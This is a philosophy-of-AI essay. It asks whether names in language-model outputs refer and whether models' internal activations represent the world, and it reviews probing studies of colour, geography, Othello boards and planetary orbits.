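The argument from numbering is weak. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a model's later layers change each word's representation according to the words around it, so the model can treat the two sorts of bat differently. It also doesn't matter much that the pieces aren't words. A photocopier responds only to patterns of light and dark, but the names in its copies still refer. The argument from training is stronger, since a system could predict text very well without intending anything.

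Kripke's aardvark example shows that a speaker can break a chain of reference by deciding to use a name for something new, not that a model's names fail to refer if the model has no intentions. Koch thinks that Kripke's requirement about intentions was there to rule out such breaks, and that training rules them out in another way.

This isn't quite right, because chatbots can use names in new ways. If a user writes, "My aardvark is called Napoleon", the chatbot will then use the name for the aardvark. And if someone asks for a character sketch of an imaginary botanist, and the chatbot happens to call her Joan Hebden, the sketch isn't about the real Hebden. What a name in an output refers to therefore depends on the user's request as well as on the training text, and in these cases the user's intentions help to determine reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye partly allow for this in their discussion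 of the word "tall", where they set aside outputs that take their meaning from the user's prompt.

They explain the apparent meaning of chatbots' outputs as a useful pretence. We read the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call ersatz meaning. We can learn a lot this way, just as we might from an accidental trail in the sand. But on their view, the false biography is strictly speaking neither true nor false, and making it perfectly accurate wouldn't change that.

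Stone and Stojnić agree that we needn't attribute intentions to chatbots, but deny that this makes their outputs meaningless. They think social conventions and the mechanisms that produce speech give human words their meanings, even when those meanings differ from what the speaker has in mind. So the biography can be false about Hebden even if no one intended to write about her. This view seems better because Hebden could reasonably complain that the text misrepresents her, and it would be strange to deny that it does on the grounds that no one meant it.

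### People who refer and words that don't

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also worry that if a model's words didn't refer, its sentences couldn't be true or false. If a model wrote a partly false biography of Peano, and "Peano" in that text referred to no one, we couldn't say that the accurate parts were true. "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under an interpretation a reader chose.

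Baggio and Murphy don't accept the inheritance view. They are internalists, who think that words work by prompting processes in a reader's mind and that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks to interpret. They think the difference is that we suspect Luke meant something. They also object that the inheritance view covers only a small part of language. We can trace "Peano" back to a man, but it is hard to see what we would trace "democracy" back to, or what place "here" would refer to in a chatbot's output.

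The objection about scope is fair, but it doesn't affect Hebden's name. Baggio and Murphy also offer a way to call the biography false while holding that neither the model nor its words refer to her. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* whatever it would have been about if a person had written it. If a person had written the biography in reply to the same question, it would have been about Hebden, so the chatbot's text is about her too, and nearly all of it is wrong.

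Baggio and Murphy can therefore agree with Koch about everything in this case except whether to use the word "refer". On both accounts, Hebden is what Cummins calls the target of the text because of how humans use her name.

### Names that a model invents

A model can also call something by a name that no human has used for it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines whether the inheritance view can explain such cases.

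Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending a version of that view. Suppose a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on the reference of the original. New sentences can also have derivative meaning. A simple program might take a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swap in another name from its source texts, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is a false sentence about Obama, even if nobody has written it before. They think that language models similarly take words from human text and combine them in ways that preserve its intelligibility.

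Lederman and Mahowald then asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so its reference to him couldn't have come from earlier uses of the name. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but hadn't tested it systematically.

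Perhaps human intentions give the new name its reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning might supply the intentions. But models without this training could probably invent names too.
- The designers might intend the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends it to report temperatures that nobody has thought of. But another team could build the same model for a different purpose.
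- The user who asks for the new name might intend it to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but say it would have to explain why words that the wind writes in sand don't refer.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the appeal to design. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of use, but holds that the model's outputs can still be true or false.

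Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model itself may have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing these to it explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who finds this view somewhat plausible should count invented names as some evidence that language models have intentions, but they don't claim to have shown that the view is correct.

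A simpler explanation is that "Marion Starlight" refers by description, as "Neptune" may have done at first. But the description doesn't clearly single out Robespierre, since Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day. The name might still refer to Robespierre if the model had settled on him before it wrote the text. One could look for evidence of that by rerunning the conversation many times from the same point and asking who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, the model had probably settled on him, but if it were sometimes Saint-Just, the model may not have settled on anyone.

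Errors therefore matter much more for an invented name than for an inherited one. A biography of "Joan Hebden" can be almost entirely false and still be about her, because other people have used her name. If the facts about Marion Starlight had been equally wrong, the description would have fitted someone else or no one. The name could then have referred to Robespierre only if something besides the text, such as a state inside the model, had connected it to him.

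### How much error a profile can absorb

Rhee thinks the debate treats reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris by how they use the word: they can describe the city, distinguish it from Paris in Texas, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. One person's profile for Paris might centre on museums and another's on a childhood holiday, but they can talk to each other about the city as long as their profiles overlap enough.

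According to Rhee, a language model can pick up parts of these profiles from human writing and store them as numbers. Models often hallucinate because they activate the wrong profile, not because they have none. The chatbot that wrote about Hebden might have applied the novelist's profile to the botanist.

Rhee doesn't say how much overlap is enough. If we counted the descriptions a profile gets right, we would return to the cluster theory, and the biography would be about the novelist. It would also be hard to explain how Luke refers to Peano, since Luke has almost no profile for him. Rhee can avoid these results because he accepts that a chain of uses connects a name to its referent, and uses profiles mainly to explain how a speaker or model handles the name in different contexts. But then the chain determines whom the biography is about, however wrong the profile is about her.

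Profiles are more useful for deciding whether a model keeps two people apart. Suppose the user objects that Hebden was a botanist and never practised law. If the chatbot drops the legal career and discusses her work on mosses, it has corrected an almost completely false account of one person. But if correcting the botanist's birthplace also changes what the chatbot writes about the novelist, nothing in its use of the name separates the two women. If a user then asked about "Joan Hebden" without further details, there might be no fact about which of them the answer was about, just as nothing settled which of the two matchboxes Sadie was thinking about.

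### Reference without tracking

On the inheritance view, a name in a system's output can refer to someone even if nothing in the system tracks that person. Lederman and Mahowald describe a very simple language model that copies single words at random from human texts. They argue that when it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, although the surrounding text is usually gibberish. Nothing in this model represents what Shakespeare was like or distinguishes him from anyone else.

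Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related point about larger models with a thought experiment. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings, and whose texts contain the same words in the same patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same internal numbers as one trained on English and would produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. A defender of the inheritance view can accept that the two models are identical inside and still say that their words refer to different things, because the words have different histories.

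That position is consistent, but it means we can't infer what is going on inside a model from what its words refer to. The chatbot's false biography is about Hebden whether the chatbot has stored accurate information about her and failed to use it, or has stored only the letters of her name. To find out whether any of its internal states are about her, we need a separate account of what such states would have to be like.

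## What would make a model's internal states about the world

When a language model processes the words "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", the distances between its activations partly match the differences between the colours. Williams discusses this result, which researchers obtained by comparing a model's activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. The activations could match the colours without being about them, because they may mirror only how people use colour words. People describe turquoise things in much the same words as blue things, so the use of colour words also matches the colours.

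This happens because structural correspondences form chains. Let *f* pair each activation with a word, and let *g* pair each word with a colour. Suppose that two activations are close together if and only if people use the paired words in similar contexts, and that people use two words in similar contexts if and only if the colours look alike. Then, for any activations *a* and *b*,

*a* and *b* are close together if and only if *g*(*f*(*a*)) and *g*(*f*(*b*)) look alike.

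A network that had learned only patterns in text would still match the colours, so the match can't show whether its activations are about the colours or the text.

Perception raises a similar problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recall Jerry Fodor's point that the causal path from a dog to someone's brain state includes the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Few people conclude that we see only our retinas. So a state isn't necessarily about an intermediate link just because the link helps cause it, but we still need a reason to say it is about the dog.

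Comparing models with each other doesn't explain what makes their internal states about the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that larger models, including models of text and models of images, arrange their activations in increasingly similar ways, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that two models can organise information alike even if nothing determines what either represents. To determine what an internal state represents, they think, we must know how it contributes to success and failure at a task.

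A state's complexity doesn't settle whether it is about the world either. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) contrasts a state that encodes statistical patterns with one that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about. On this view, even an elaborate encoding of text may capture only statistical patterns. But the later layers of a network receive only lists of numbers in either case, so we need a way to tell the two kinds of state apart.

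### Williams's two tests

Williams adapts Shea's account of exploited correspondences to language models and splits the question in two. A relation among internal states that mirrors one in the world passes the test of *causal sensitivity* if the network's processing responds to it. The relation among vervets' alarm calls that matches the predators' heights would fail this test, because a vervet doesn't compare one call with another.

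Williams discusses a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave language models the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. The answer depended on a vector that certain layers added to the activation. In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, "Poland" might be (2, 5) and the added vector (3, 1), giving (5, 6), which is near "Warsaw". The same vector often pushed a model from "China" towards "Beijing", though in 37 per cent of cases adding it had no effect. Williams speculates that a model may find the vector by comparing "France" with "Paris". If so, its processing responds to a relation between activations, not just to each one by itself.

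A relation passes the test of *success relevance* if the system does better the more closely the relation matches something outside the system. The connections between a rat's place cells would pass, because a closer match with the distances between places helps the rat find short routes.

With a language model, we first have to say what it is succeeding at. When a model answers "Warsaw", we could say that it has named the capital of Poland or that it has predicted which word people would write next.

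### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". This is now an error if the model's task is to name the capital, but the answer is as good as before if the task is to predict what people write.

Pretraining rewards prediction. The usual penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that 95 per cent of new texts say "Warsaw" and 5 per cent say "Kraków". A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average penalty of about 0.20. A model with these probabilities reversed is right about Poland, but its average penalty is about 2.85. Further pretraining on these texts would push it back towards "Warsaw".

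Williams, like Shea, determines a system's task from the history of its behaviour. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, and they kept this habit because such things were usually food. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs normally do. In pretraining, a model keeps the habits that helped it predict the next word, and training does not penalise a false continuation if people were likely to write it.

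Fine-tuning can add a different standard. In one common method, people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the raters prefer some answers because they are true, their truth is part of why the model gives such answers. Williams concludes that a model with this history can have the task of answering truthfully, so after the move, "Warsaw" is an error.

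Knowing the task isn't enough to tell us what a particular state is about. A pretrained model might have to continue a story whose narrator is bad at geography. It could start from the actual capitals and alter them to suit the narrator, using states about capitals to predict false sentences. Or it could rely only on which names tend to occur together.

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these. Researchers would alter the activations in some layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, separately alter them to match the statistics of the words more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. Williams expects many, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". For a model with only pretraining, performing better means producing more probable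 outputs, so Williams criticises an existing intervention study for grading such models on whether their answers were true.

A state can pass both tests and still be wrong about Poland, or even about every country. If every country moved its capital overnight, a model fine-tuned for truth would have all the capitals wrong. Changing its activations to match the new capitals would still improve its answers, so its success would still depend on how well those activations matched the capitals. Williams's account excludes only a relation that never matched the capitals well enough to explain how the model came to answer as it does.

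### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors inside a model could be about anything apart from how people interpret them. They argue that an internal state is about a thing if it meets two conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing, because a causal connection makes the one correlate with the other.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

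The second condition makes error possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but they also fire when someone looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a figure in which people see a triangle whose sides aren't drawn. Because natural selection favoured these neurons for detecting edges, their firing is an error when there is no edge.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* that language models meet the selection condition. To say what training selects, they distinguish weights from activations. Weights are the adjustable numbers that training changes, and they last, whereas an activation exists only while the network processes a particular text. So training can't preserve an individual activation, but it does preserve weights that produce activations of a certain type, such as the type that occurs when a text mentions Poland.

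Text connects models to the world indirectly, because the people who wrote it interacted with the things they wrote about. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most of us learn about quarks and ancient cities. Williams doubts that the connection is good enough, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, but text is a much better guide to what coconuts are like in general, and a model's internal states could carry information about that.

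Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways a model could meet the second condition. The main one is fine-tuning on people's preferences. In a simplified case, judges choose whichever of two answers contains more truths and fewer falsehoods, and developers make the model more likely to give the chosen answers. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the facts because they help to produce those answers.

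More tentatively, they argue that pretraining can be enough in limited domains. Their main example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in a board game from lists of moves. Experiments suggest that its activations encode the board position and affect its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello, used in one such study, has far too many possible positions for a model to memorise. Keeping track of the board is therefore a good way to predict the next move.

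This is good evidence that prediction can favour states that encode more than which symbols tend to occur together. It is weaker evidence that these states are about anything outside the text, because a list of moves determines the position. If a computer generated the games, there may never have been a board. Text about Poland, by contrast, doesn't determine where its capital is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to examples in a user's prompt. If the prompt pairs several colour words with the colours' numerical coordinates, a model can often give the coordinates for the next word, and whether they are correct depends on the colour itself. They suggest that the model selects suitable activations as it processes the examples. But the model's weights don't change, and nothing in it persists because it succeeded, so this is selection only in a loose sense.

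On this account too, a state can be wrong about its object most of the time. Suppose a model is trained to identify which of four regions a town is in. Guessing would give the right answer 25 per cent of the time. If some state raised that to 40 per cent, training would favour it for carrying information about the towns, although the model would still be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

### The same network with a different history

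Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since pretraining gives models most of their abilities and fine-tuning adds relatively little. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. This seems right, since a frog has states that are about flies even though its abilities are modest.

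Søgaard (2025) raises a harder objection in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that fine-tuning leaves all its weights unchanged. If a model's states can be about the world only after fine-tuning, then this model's states come to be about the world even though the network is exactly the same. Søgaard adds that people constantly copy models and develop the copies in different directions, so some copies would have states about the world while identical ones didn't.

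Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical networks can differ in whether their states are about the world. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They say its states would not be about anything, although a little fine-tuning would change that.

Ordinary copying is not a serious problem for theories that base what a state is about on its history, because a copy's weights come from the original and so share its history. It is stranger that a model could acquire a function without changing, but a stone does this when someone starts using it to hold a door open. The practical drawback of these theories is that we can't discover what a model's states are about by examining only the network. We also need to know how developers trained it.

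### Facts and raters' beliefs

Even with the full history, fine-tuning may not give a model states about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human *beliefs*, as expressed in text and in people's ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, also objects that the selection of language models depends on human raters for its connection to the world. Cojocariu argues that theories based on selection gained their credibility from the case of organisms that had to find food and escape predators.

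The Polish example shows why this is a serious objection. Suppose that the raters haven't heard about the move to Kraków. They will prefer the answer "Warsaw", and fine-tuning will reinforce it. If the capital had not moved but the raters had believed a rumour that it had, fine-tuning would have reinforced "Kraków". We can express this with probabilities. Let *R* be the event that an answer wins the rater's preference, *a* the answer, *b* what the rater believes and *w* the actual fact. Then

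P(*R* | *a*, *b*, *w*) = P(*R* | *a*, *b*).

Once we know what the model answered and what the rater believes, the location of the capital makes no further difference to the reward. By contrast, if the frog swallows a pebble, it gets no nourishment, whatever anyone believes about pebbles.

One could answer that facts explain why raters agree with each other. Thousands of people believe that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and careful raters look things up. A state that tracks the capitals will therefore satisfy most raters most of the time. But a state that tracks what people commonly believe about capitals will satisfy them at least as often, and more often when a mistake is common. Where belief and fact always agreed during training, the history of rewards gives no clear reason to say that the state is about one rather than the other. So the objection shows that Coelho Mollo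 and Millière's main route needs something more, though it doesn't establish that these states are about beliefs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things about it. If so, the objection weakens claims about what models' states represent more than claims about what models can do.

One reply is to stop relying on training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it for. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of its functions, whatever its training rewarded. An internal state that helps the chatbot answer by carrying information about capitals has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the capital when it fails to do so.

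The engineers don't have to know that the state exists for it to have a function. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and they knew nothing about these plates. Forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals helped the concrete survive.

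This avoids the problem about raters, and it fits how researchers talk about representation, since they mostly want to explain what a model does in its present job. But a polling company could use the same model to predict what people *think* the capital of Poland is. The same state would then be about a city for one customer and about public opinion for another. That may be acceptable, because the use of a table also determined its target in Cummins's chess program. Still, it makes what a state is about depend on human purposes, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière had hoped to explain how a model's states could have meaning of their own.

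A state can also be wrong on this account, but not every time. It acquires the function of carrying certain information only if carrying that information has helped the system do its job.

### Code, answer keys and robots

The objection about raters applies only if people's opinions determine the reward, but developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the result. If a model has to write code that sorts a list, the program can run the code on ten lists and give a reward only if all ten come out in order. Internal states that help the model anticipate what code will do can therefore meet the selection condition without depending on anyone's beliefs about that code.

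Such a reward is still limited by what the test covers. If the ten lists contain only positive numbers, code that fails on negative numbers earns the same reward as code that handles them correctly. Training then favours states that carry information about how code behaves on lists like those in the test.

Rewards for correct answers only sometimes depend directly on the facts. A program can calculate whether 391 is 17 times 23. But to grade an answer about a country's capital, it has to compare that answer with a stored one, which someone wrote down because they believed it. If the stored answer is still "Warsaw" after Poland's capital moves to Kraków, the model is rewarded for matching an outdated belief, just as it would be by a badly informed rater.

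Physical action offers a more direct standard. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, bodily states and movements combined. They think training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help choose actions that change the world as intended. A robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place doesn't pick it up, even if everyone watching believes the cup is there.

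How such a model learns matters. Many robots learn by copying recorded movements, and a model that only copies them is predicting what someone did, much as a pretrained language model predicts what someone wrote. The recordings carry information about cups, because the person who made them had to reach for real ones. But training would penalise the model for faithfully copying a movement that misses the cup only if it rewarded picking the cup up.

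A camera or a robotic body is not enough by itself to make a model's internal states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to continue these recordings would have far more information about the world than one trained on text, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They also discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps for a robot. Asked to help with a spilled drink, the model might have the robot look for a sponge. They conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about, because nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded.

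A robot's internal states about the objects it handles can be systematically distorted. Suppose one state always represents a cup as a fifth further away than it is, and later layers have learned to shorten the reach to match. The robot will still pick up the cup every time. It seems better to say that this state uses a different scale than that it is wrong, just as a traveller who knows a map's scale isn't misled by it. A distortion is an error when the rest of the network doesn't compensate for it.

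Each of these rewards affects only certain states. Learning to pick up cups may give a model states about cups, but it won't give the model any about Polish politics. No program could check claims about the life of a retired botanist like Joan Hebden. Anything a model has stored about her must come from what people wrote and how they rated its answers, so the problem about belief remains for states about her even if training with other rewards solves it for states about sorting lists.

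### How wrong a state could be

How accurate a state is depends on what it is about, so the same state can be more accurate on one of these accounts than on another. Suppose that a model's activations place four cities in the order London, New York, Rome, Miami. As a ranking from north to south, this has one error, because Rome is slightly further north than New York, though many people would make the same mistake. The order also happens to be correct as a ranking from coldest to warmest by average annual temperature.

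| If the state is about | Correct order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | London, Rome, New York, Miami | 5 of 6 |
| What many people believe about latitude | London, New York, Rome, Miami | 6 of 6 |
| Average temperature | London, New York, Rome, Miami | 6 of 6 |

If training rewarded agreement with raters who also placed Rome too far south, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* implies that the model's state is about the raters' beliefs and contains no error. If the model had instead learned by steering ships or aircraft, and had done worse whenever it placed Rome too far south, the state would be about latitude and slightly wrong. The row about temperature points to another possibility, which Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in their blog post. A model may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. Its state may then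 seem to represent one thing poorly when it actually represents something else well.

Williams's experiment could help separate these cases. Researchers could move Rome north of New York in the activations and see whether the model did better or worse by the standard used in its training. To distinguish latitude from temperature, they would also need cities whose temperatures are unusual for their latitude, such as Quito, which is almost on the equator but cool because it is nearly three kilometres above sea level.

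None of these accounts requires a minimum score. A state that scored zero, like the reversed map of the four towns, would be as useful as a perfect one if later layers reversed its order. A state that got half the pairs right in no particular pattern would be useless, so training would not have preserved it for its information about latitude.

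## How accurately models' internal structure matches the world

Researchers have scored models' activations against colours, places, dates, board positions, orbits and streets, much as we scored the map of four towns. Each score measures how accurate the activations are *if* they are about the thing the researchers chose. We need other evidence, such as interventions or the pattern of the errors, to judge whether they are about that thing.

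### Colour words

The match between colour words and colours that Williams discusses comes from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), who tested the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used the CIELAB colour space, in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They placed each colour word at the average position of the samples people had given that name. They kept the 18 most common words, including "turquoise" and "maroon".

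For each pair of words, they worked out how similar the two colours are and how similar the model's two activations are. They then checked whether both measures rank the pairs in the same order, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

For example, violet looks more like purple than like olive. If the activation for "violet" is also closer to that for "purple" than to that for "olive", the comparison agrees. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words appeared in sentences from the web, so about 63 per cent of the comparisons agreed. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours at random, no model's score was statistically significant.

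They also fitted a linear map from the activations to the colours and measured how much more of the variation it explained than a map fitted to shuffled colours. BERT scored up to 0.76, but a simple table of which words occur near each colour word scored up to 0.72. Since such a table only records text, a high score on this second measure is hardly evidence that BERT's activations are about colours rather than words. The tables did clearly worse than BERT on the first measure, scoring between 0.11 and 0.17.

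The errors don't settle the matter either. Words that tend to occur in fixed combinations, as "white" does in "white wine", matched the colours less well. We would expect this if the activations were about how people use the words, but also if they were about the colours and the model had learned about colours from misleading text.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world. They recorded the activation at the end of each name and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. They also fitted probes for the death dates of historical figures and the dates of songs, books, films and news headlines.

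They scored each probe on names that they had not used to fit it, with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average, added up)

Suppose three towns lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees north, and the probe's estimates are 14, 30 and 46. Its squared errors add up to 32. Guessing 30 every time would give 800, so R² is 1 − 32/800, or 0.96.

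A probe's high R² does not show that the model has anything like a map. If the model's activations recorded only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn to add a country's average coordinates whenever its direction was active. The probe would put every French town in the middle of France and still score well across the world, even though the countries' locations would be stored in the probe rather than the model.

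Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out a whole country when they fitted the probe, and then asking it to place that country's towns. They measured the *proximity error*, which is the share of names whose estimated positions are closer to a place's true position than the probe's estimate for that place. Zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters:

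| Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with the whole country, state, borough or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, books and films | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

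Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error, but the probe still did much better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, though not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, because its activations might record larger or smaller regions instead of countries. They also found individual neurons whose activity varies with place or date, and intervened on them to check that the model uses them.

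On the inheritance view, the New York result shows that a name in a model's output can refer to a place even when the model has little accurate information about its location. When Llama-2 prints "Borden Avenue Bridge", one of the names in the test, the name would refer to that bridge even if the model's activations contain almost nothing about where it is.

Larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved this mathematically in 2026, and that many of the similarities Huh and colleagues had found between models disappeared once this effect was corrected for. Testing a probe on new names guards against some accidental matches, but not against the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, supplies the geography.

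*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces to a smaller Llama-2 model's activations for the places and works of art that Gurnee and Tegmark used. It examines the shape of the match as well as its strength, because dates could lie along a bent line that keeps them in order but distorts the intervals between them, making the structure less accurate.

### Capitals, boards and grids

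Interventions can show that a model uses some structure, but that structure may be wrong. As Williams notes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's vector for getting from a country to its capital often made the right capital more likely without making it the model's answer. Cases where the vector had no effect at all were rarer on other tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense. Even so, the models seem to use a roughly constant step from country to capital. But this experiment tests whether a model applies a common relation rather than whether its answers are true. A model that always gave a country's largest city as its capital could also use a constant step, from "Australia" to "Sydney" and from "Turkey" to "Istanbul".

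With Othello there is less doubt about the right answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues' move-predicting network uses a representation of the board, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read it (reviewed in Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). But the probe's success depended on whether it had to report the pieces' actual colours or swap them according to whose turn it was. A low score can therefore mean that the researchers are misreading an accurate board, as with the reversed map of the four towns.

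Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested two of Li's networks using only their outputs. Two different openings can lead to the same position, and a network that keeps track of positions should then allow the same continuations after both. For each pair of such openings, they generated 30 continuations after one and checked whether the network gave every move in them a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other. The *compression* score is the proportion of pairs in which every move met this threshold. The network trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

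Both networks had predicted legal moves almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the second network finished only 5 per cent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the first.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the board instead. The predicted boards were often wrong, but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. We could call this a rough representation of the board or an accurate representation of which moves are legal. The original training supports the second description, because it rewarded only predicting the next move.

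Arghal and colleagues studied a more recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to steer an agent to a goal, one step at a time, on a walled grid drawn in text. A nonlinear probe trained on the activations just before the model began to reason identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, and 75.7 per cent at best. A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurred, often showing the agent or the goal in several neighbouring cells, but the probe's best guess at their positions was off by less than two steps on average.

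On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the decoded map had been the real one. That suggests the model was acting on an inaccurate map. However, in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. When Arghal and colleagues changed activations at the positions the probe had read, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. The whole grid was still in its prompt, so it may not have needed the inaccurate map. The results are decent evidence that the activations carry information about the grid, but weak evidence that the model uses them as a map.

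### Planets

In the same 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and the sun depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them:

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa and colleagues used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small invented tasks in which the right answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that works with these quantities should give related answers for orbits where the quantities are similar. So they measured how well the network's answers for one orbit predicted its answers for another, and compared the result with that of a system given the quantities directly. The network did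 badly, often treating very similar situations differently and very different ones alike.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) and did not depend on distance. For the system that received the true quantities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

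Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training nothing indicated that neighbouring intervals were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

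Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make them more robust. What the networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler did before Newton, while a network given two seems to calculate the force. The networks given more positions predicted orbits more accurately over many steps.

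So two networks can learn the same task and organise it very differently without either being wrong about the planets. The ellipse network probably represents the orbit's shape accurately, and the force can be partly worked out from that shape. If we scored the network only against forces, we might call it a slightly inaccurate representation of gravity. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so interventions are still needed to show which quantities each network uses.

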